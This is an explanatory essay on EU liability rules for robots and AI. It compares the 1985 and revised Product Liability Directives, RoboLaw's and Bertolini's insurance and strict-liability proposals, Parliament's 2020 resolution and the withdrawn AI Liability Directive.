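Suppose a robot's arm jerks during a kidney operation and tears a woman's artery. She suspects the control software, and the producer blames the surgeon.

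Under the 1985 rules, she has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The recording might settle the matter, but whether she can get it depends on national court procedure. She could instead sue the surgeon under national law, but would then normally have to prove that the surgeon was careless.

Under RoboLaw's proposal, she would receive the recording on request. She could sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for the machine's failure, but her right to sue the producer would be limited. Bertolini worried that patients would otherwise turn ordinary malpractice claims into product claims, because strict liability is easier to establish than a surgeon's negligence. Producers might then face lawsuits over robots that had worked properly, which could deter new companies from entering a market that badly needed competition.

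The hospital could still recover its costs from the producer if the robot had malfunctioned, so the producer was only partly protected. In his section on driverless cars, Bertolini wrote that letting an insurer recover from the producer would do little to reduce the chilling effect. A hospital might bring fewer weak claims than patients would, but the producer would still pay for real failures. Bertolini did not specify what the woman would have to prove against the hospital.

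Under the revised directive, she can sue the producer. If a medical report makes her claim plausible, the court can order the producer to hand over the recording, and must presume a defect if the producer fails to do so. If the recording shows that the arm moved without a command, she can probably rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. If the recording is inconclusive, she can try the fallback for complex cases. A mistake by the surgeon that contributed to the injury does not reduce the producer's liability to her. This was also true under the 1985 rules.

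All this assumes a new robot. The 1985 rules will cover many operations for as long as hospitals keep their older machines.

RoboLaw and the revised directive both give an injured patient a way to see the data, but RoboLaw's is more generous because she would not have to go to court first. The directive also does not require robots to record data, though the AI Act's logging duty should require this of high-risk systems once it applies. The shared concern with evidence does not show that RoboLaw influenced the directive, since the directive's articles do not mention RoboLaw and courts in some countries could already order disclosure.

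RoboLaw treated lawsuits against producers as a cost to reduce, at least for devices that society wants, whereas the directive makes them easier to win, regardless of how valuable the device is to its users.

### Is a defect still the right test?

In his 2025 study for Parliament, Bertolini objects that the reform changes procedure but leaves the main weakness in place. Victims must still establish a defect, with or without a presumption, and a defect means a lack of safety. He expects unsafe designs to be rare in a heavily regulated economy, but a carefully designed AI system may still hurt someone. For example, a surgical robot might meet every standard and outperform most surgeons, but occasionally misread a patient's tissue. Disclosure of evidence would not help that patient if it showed that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect.

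He also criticises the directive for keeping the development risk defence and excluding damage to the product itself. When an expensive autonomous machine crashes, the machine may be the largest loss, and its owner then has little reason to sue under the directive. He argues that the old system failed, citing how few cases victims brought under the 1985 directive and how even fewer they won. This evidence is suggestive, but court records miss any claims that insurers settled privately. He would prefer to make a single operator strictly liable for high-risk AI, which would make most of the new rules on evidence unnecessary.

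His objection is strong when a machine causes harm while working as designed, but weaker in the case of the jerking arm, where the patient's problem is finding out what happened.

The Commission proposed the reform for reasons given in the directive's preamble. Producers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", according to a passage quoted by National Law Review, so the law should lighten the victim's burden. According to the Danish text, published by Denmark's parliament, Folketinget, victims have also had trouble collecting evidence as products have become more complex, and the reform will encourage the use of new technologies, including AI.

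This nearly reverses the argument about chilling effects. Liability may discourage producers, but people may also avoid a new machine if they doubt that anyone will compensate them when it fails. In his 2025 study, Bertolini accepts that uncertainty about compensation discourages users as well as developers. Neither his study nor the preamble measures which effect is larger.

Januschewsky, who is about to test his first app with outside users, thinks that the new liability rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does. The directive makes one concession to these firms by allowing a manufacturer that uses their code to agree not to pass the cost of a claim on to them. Victims can still sue them directly.

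The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, including its costs and benefits and whether producers can still get liability insurance. If insurers stop covering surgical robots or prostheses, that would support Bertolini's 2014 prediction.

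## Operator liability, insurance and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes a defect easier to establish, but victims must still establish one. RoboLaw looked for ways to compensate victims without this requirement, and in 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would do so for the riskiest AI. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive instead kept fault as the basis for liability and tried to make it easier to establish.

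### Insurance for cars, a fund for prostheses

In the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini considered two ways for insurance to compensate a driver injured when a driverless car swerves into hers. Under third-party insurance, the law would require the driverless car's owner to buy a policy, and that insurer would pay. Under first-party insurance, the injured driver would claim on her own policy, or from a special fund, and would only have to show that a driverless car was involved. He thought the two could work about equally well and suggested choosing whichever was easier to introduce. Either should apply across the EU, so that owners could drive abroad.

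The Tilburg team, which studied self-driving cars for the project, leaned towards the second. The project's final report on CORDIS says Sweden's first-party system deserves "serious consideration", as an addition to the third-party insurance common elsewhere in the EU or even a replacement for it. Maurice Schellekens of Tilburg wrote the chapter on cars in the Guidelines, as well as *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015).

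The two RoboLaw teams disagreed about whether insurance should replace the producer's liability or supplement it. Tilburg hoped that insurance would reduce the chilling effect while product liability continued to give manufacturers a reason to build safe cars. Bertolini doubted that insurance alone would be enough and suggested exempting manufacturers whose cars met strict technical standards.

Bertolini did not expect ordinary insurance to work for prostheses, since they, unlike cars, have few users and their accidents are hard to predict. He therefore proposed a no-fault scheme that the state would run or at least subsidise. It would cover every accident involving a prosthesis, except those caused on purpose or by something entirely unrelated to the device. Producers would pay in through a tax or a share of the sale price, and the state could add money as part of its support for disabled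 people. In return, wearers could not sue the producer of a certified device.

Such funds usually pay less than a court would award, but they pay sooner and more reliably. New Zealand has the most comprehensive one, and Bertolini also mentioned funds in Sweden and France. He acknowledged that people may take less care when a fund pays, and relied on safety standards, administrative penalties and criminal law to limit this. He did not estimate what the fund would cost, although the state might have to cover much of it.

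### One party pays first

Bertolini later turned these separate proposals into a general principle. In *The legal issues of robotics*, a response to Parliament's work on robots published online by Robohub, he warned that product liability and ordinary liability rules would overlap as people and machines worked together, causing uncertainty and lawsuits. He set out a fuller answer in a July 2020 study for the Legal Affairs Committee. That study has the same main title as his 2025 study.

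Under what Bertolini calls a risk management approach, the law names in advance one party who must pay the victim, whether or not that party was careless. This should be the party best able to identify the risk, reduce it and manage its cost, for example by insuring against it. That party can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. He models this on EU consumer law. If a new washing machine does not work, the buyer goes back to the shop, and the shop can claim against the manufacturer.

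The rule is meant for accidents that any of several parties could have caused. After a crash, the victim may be sure that the carmaker, the software company or the owner caused it, but be unable to prove which, and might lose against all of them. If the law makes one of them liable in advance, the victim gets paid and the others can argue about the cause afterwards.

Bertolini would vary the responsible party by application. For drones, he chose the operator. For industrial robots, he saw no urgent need for change, because workplace insurance already compensates injured workers. For diagnostic software, he wanted the hospital or the producer to pay, so that doctors would not practise defensively for fear of being sued.

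In 2014 he had wanted to exempt the makers of certified driverless cars from liability, but he now left open whether the owner or the manufacturer should pay. He had also worried that a right to recover from the producer would preserve the chilling effect, whereas he now saw that right as part of the solution. His priority had moved from protecting producers towards compensating victims. He still doubted that compulsory insurance suited every technology, and he again suggested a fund, usually with a cap on payments, where the market was small or accident data were lacking.

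This study cites RoboLaw's Guidelines, with Palmerini as first author, as the first source of its criteria for choosing technologies to study more closely: novelty, expected impact and how widely they will spread. It also cites the 2014 Parliament paper to support the claim that AI applications differ profoundly from one another. Neither citation concerns the rule that one party pays first. But the study, like the one from 2025, also cites "Liability and Risk Management in Robotics", a 2016 chapter by Palmerini and Bertolini, so Palmerini may have had a larger part in the risk management idea than her sections of the 2014 paper suggest.

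### A €5,000 loss

Bertolini observed in 2020 that product liability cases in Europe tend to involve simple products, serious harm such as that caused by medicines, or businesses that can afford to sue. He expected automation to produce many smaller losses that nobody would take to court.

An example with invented figures shows why. A care robot leaves a tap running and floods a tenant's flat, causing €5,000 of damage. Proving that the robot was defective would cost her €8,000. If she cannot recover that cost, suing and winning would leave her €3,000 worse off than doing nothing, so she does not claim.

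In countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, the claimant gains €5,000 if she wins and loses €8,000 if she does not. Suing is then worthwhile on average only if her chance of winning is above 8/13, or about 62 percent. If she also had to pay the other side's costs after losing, she would need a higher chance of winning.

Suppose instead that the company operating the robots has to pay whether or not there was a defect, and that one robot in 1,000 causes a €5,000 flood. A company with 10,000 robots would expect ten floods, costing €50,000. It could cover them by adding €5 to the price of each robot, plus the cost of handling claims. The floods do the same damage under either rule, but under this one every customer pays a small amount and nobody is left with a €5,000 bill.

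This comparison depends heavily on the cost of proof, which the revised Product Liability Directive should reduce through its rules on disclosure and its presumptions. If that cost fell to €2,000, the tenant would gain €3,000 by winning, even without recovering her costs, and the case for strict liability would be weaker.

The number of units also matters. A company with only 50 robotic hands would have about a 5 percent chance of a €5,000 loss, but a single loss would cost €100 per hand. The company would also struggle to find out how large the risk was. If the true rate were one in 100, the right charge would be €50 per hand, yet 50 hands would still cause no loss more often than not. A small market may therefore need a fund.

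### Parliament's resolution of October 2020

On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission for a law on civil liability for AI. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, led the work. According to Bertolini's 2025 study, the text would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, would excuse them.

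For all other AI, the resolution kept fault-based liability but reversed the burden of proof. The operator would have to pay unless it could show that it had taken reasonable care, for instance by choosing a suitable system and monitoring how it worked. The tenant of the flooded flat would therefore not have to prove that the company was at fault.

The resolution resembles Bertolini's approach in making the party that controls the risk pay first, but an expert group appointed by the Commission had also recommended strict liability for operators in 2019. The Legal Affairs Committee had drafted the resolution before he finished his 2020 study, which discusses the draft.

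Bertolini also disagreed with important parts of the design. Parliament chose a horizontal law based on risk, but he thought there were no data for separating high-risk from low-risk AI. He wanted one party to answer to the victim, whereas Parliament made all the operators of a system liable together, including the business using it and the company running it in the background. He advised the committee and shared its general aim, but these differences suggest the resolution was not simply his plan, let alone RoboLaw's.

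### What the Commission proposed instead

The Commission published its proposal for an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with its proposal to revise the Product Liability Directive. The AI liability proposal did not include strict liability for operators. Victims would still sue under national fault-based law, but with two new advantages. *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, summarises both. Courts could order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, and they could presume a causal link, which the defendant could try to disprove.

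The proposal would have been particularly useful for harms that product liability does not cover. *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, a September 2024 news report by Agence Europe, mentions discrimination as one of them. For example, a woman who suspected that recruitment software had rejected her because of her age could ask the court for evidence about how the software worked. She would still have to prove that the employer had broken a duty meant to prevent such discrimination, but the presumption could then help her connect that breach to her rejection.

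The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Bertolini had argued against that standard in 2020 because it copies the weaknesses of existing law. If ordinary liability rules leave many victims uncompensated, applying the same standard to AI would do so as well.

His 2025 study adds more practical objections. The presumption covered only part of the causal chain, and a victim had to prove a lot before it applied. It also fitted badly with some national rules. In a malpractice case, for example, the judge assesses how the doctor behaved in the circumstances, which is a different question from whether someone broke a specific duty concerning AI. He expected courts to find the presumption so awkward to apply that they would turn to national strict liability rules wherever they could.

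The proposal was modest enough that governments could keep their own fault-based rules, but they still did not agree on it.

### The withdrawal

Parliament suspended its work on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Legal Affairs Committee then asked Parliament's research service for another assessment, published on 19 September 2024. According to the European Parliament's page, the researchers wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. They discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. A law for all software would have been even further from RoboLaw's case-by-case approach than a law for all AI.

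Members disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed common rules at all. The committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025, and twelve days later the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, citing the lack of agreement on a final text. In April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that the Commission had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them before presenting more.

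Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that many members of Parliament criticised the decision. Voss wanted to continue work on the directive and had planned for a final vote in February 2026. Poland, which chaired the meetings of national governments in the first half of 2025, had also shown interest in continuing. But in May 2025, Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October 2025.

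There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the revised Product Liability Directive did not yet apply and nobody could tell how many victims it would leave without compensation. Bertolini warns, however, that member states might legislate on their own in the meantime. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. Once companies and courts have adapted to different national rules, he argues, replacing them with common ones will be much harder.

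He also rejects the argument that withdrawing the directive simplifies regulation. He thinks it makes little sense to impose detailed duties on companies before they sell a system but leave out liability rules, because companies may then face a different liability regime in each country. This is a fair warning, but companies already deal with different national liability laws. Withdrawal makes their position worse only if countries add new and conflicting rules for AI.

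### Bertolini's four options

Bertolini's second study appeared on 24 July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it was complete. Despite Agence Europe's headline, it was not a decision by Parliament to revive the directive. Parliament commissioned the study, but the opinions in it are Bertolini's own. He compared four options, which he ranked as follows, from best to worst:

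1. Rewrite the proposal to make those responsible for high-risk AI strictly liable.
2. Rewrite it to add a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI, which would list the defendant's duties and reverse the burden of proof.
3. Withdraw it.
4. Adopt it without major changes.

Bertolini ranked the existing proposal below having no directive, even though it would have given victims some help. He thought the help would be small and that national rules would diverge either way. If the EU adopted a weak directive, lawmakers could also say that they had dealt with the problem, and a better law would become harder to pass. That political prediction is uncertain, though the 1985 product liability rules lasted almost forty years before the EU replaced them. Bertolini would have accepted the second option as a compromise if strict liability lacked political support. The withdrawal left the EU with the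 third option, which was to have no directive.

For the first option, he borrowed the strict liability article from Parliament's 2020 resolution but changed who would be liable. He preferred a regulation to a directive, so that the same rule would apply everywhere. He expected companies to insure themselves and include the premium in their prices, as in the €5 example. Safer systems would cost less to insure and could therefore sell for less.

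He also expected fewer and better lawsuits against manufacturers. A company that had paid for several similar accidents would be well placed to spot a common design flaw. It could negotiate a lower price, change supplier or bring a single claim under the revised Product Liability Directive. In such a claim, its technical knowledge would help it use the new rules on evidence, and the victims would not have to wait for the result.

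The study's abstract calls for a single responsible operator, but Bertolini later says he would rather make both the provider and the deployer liable, each for its own activities, because the AI Act already defines those two roles. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Holding both liable would fit the Act better, but a victim might again have to work out whose activity caused the harm, which is the problem a single operator was meant to solve.

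Limiting strict liability to high-risk systems creates another difficulty. A woman injured because a care robot's arm failed to stop could rely on strict liability, but she probably could not if she fell ill because the same robot failed to remind her to take her medicine. Bertolini accepts such gaps because he would rather leave out some systems that matter than leave everyone unsure which ones the law covers.
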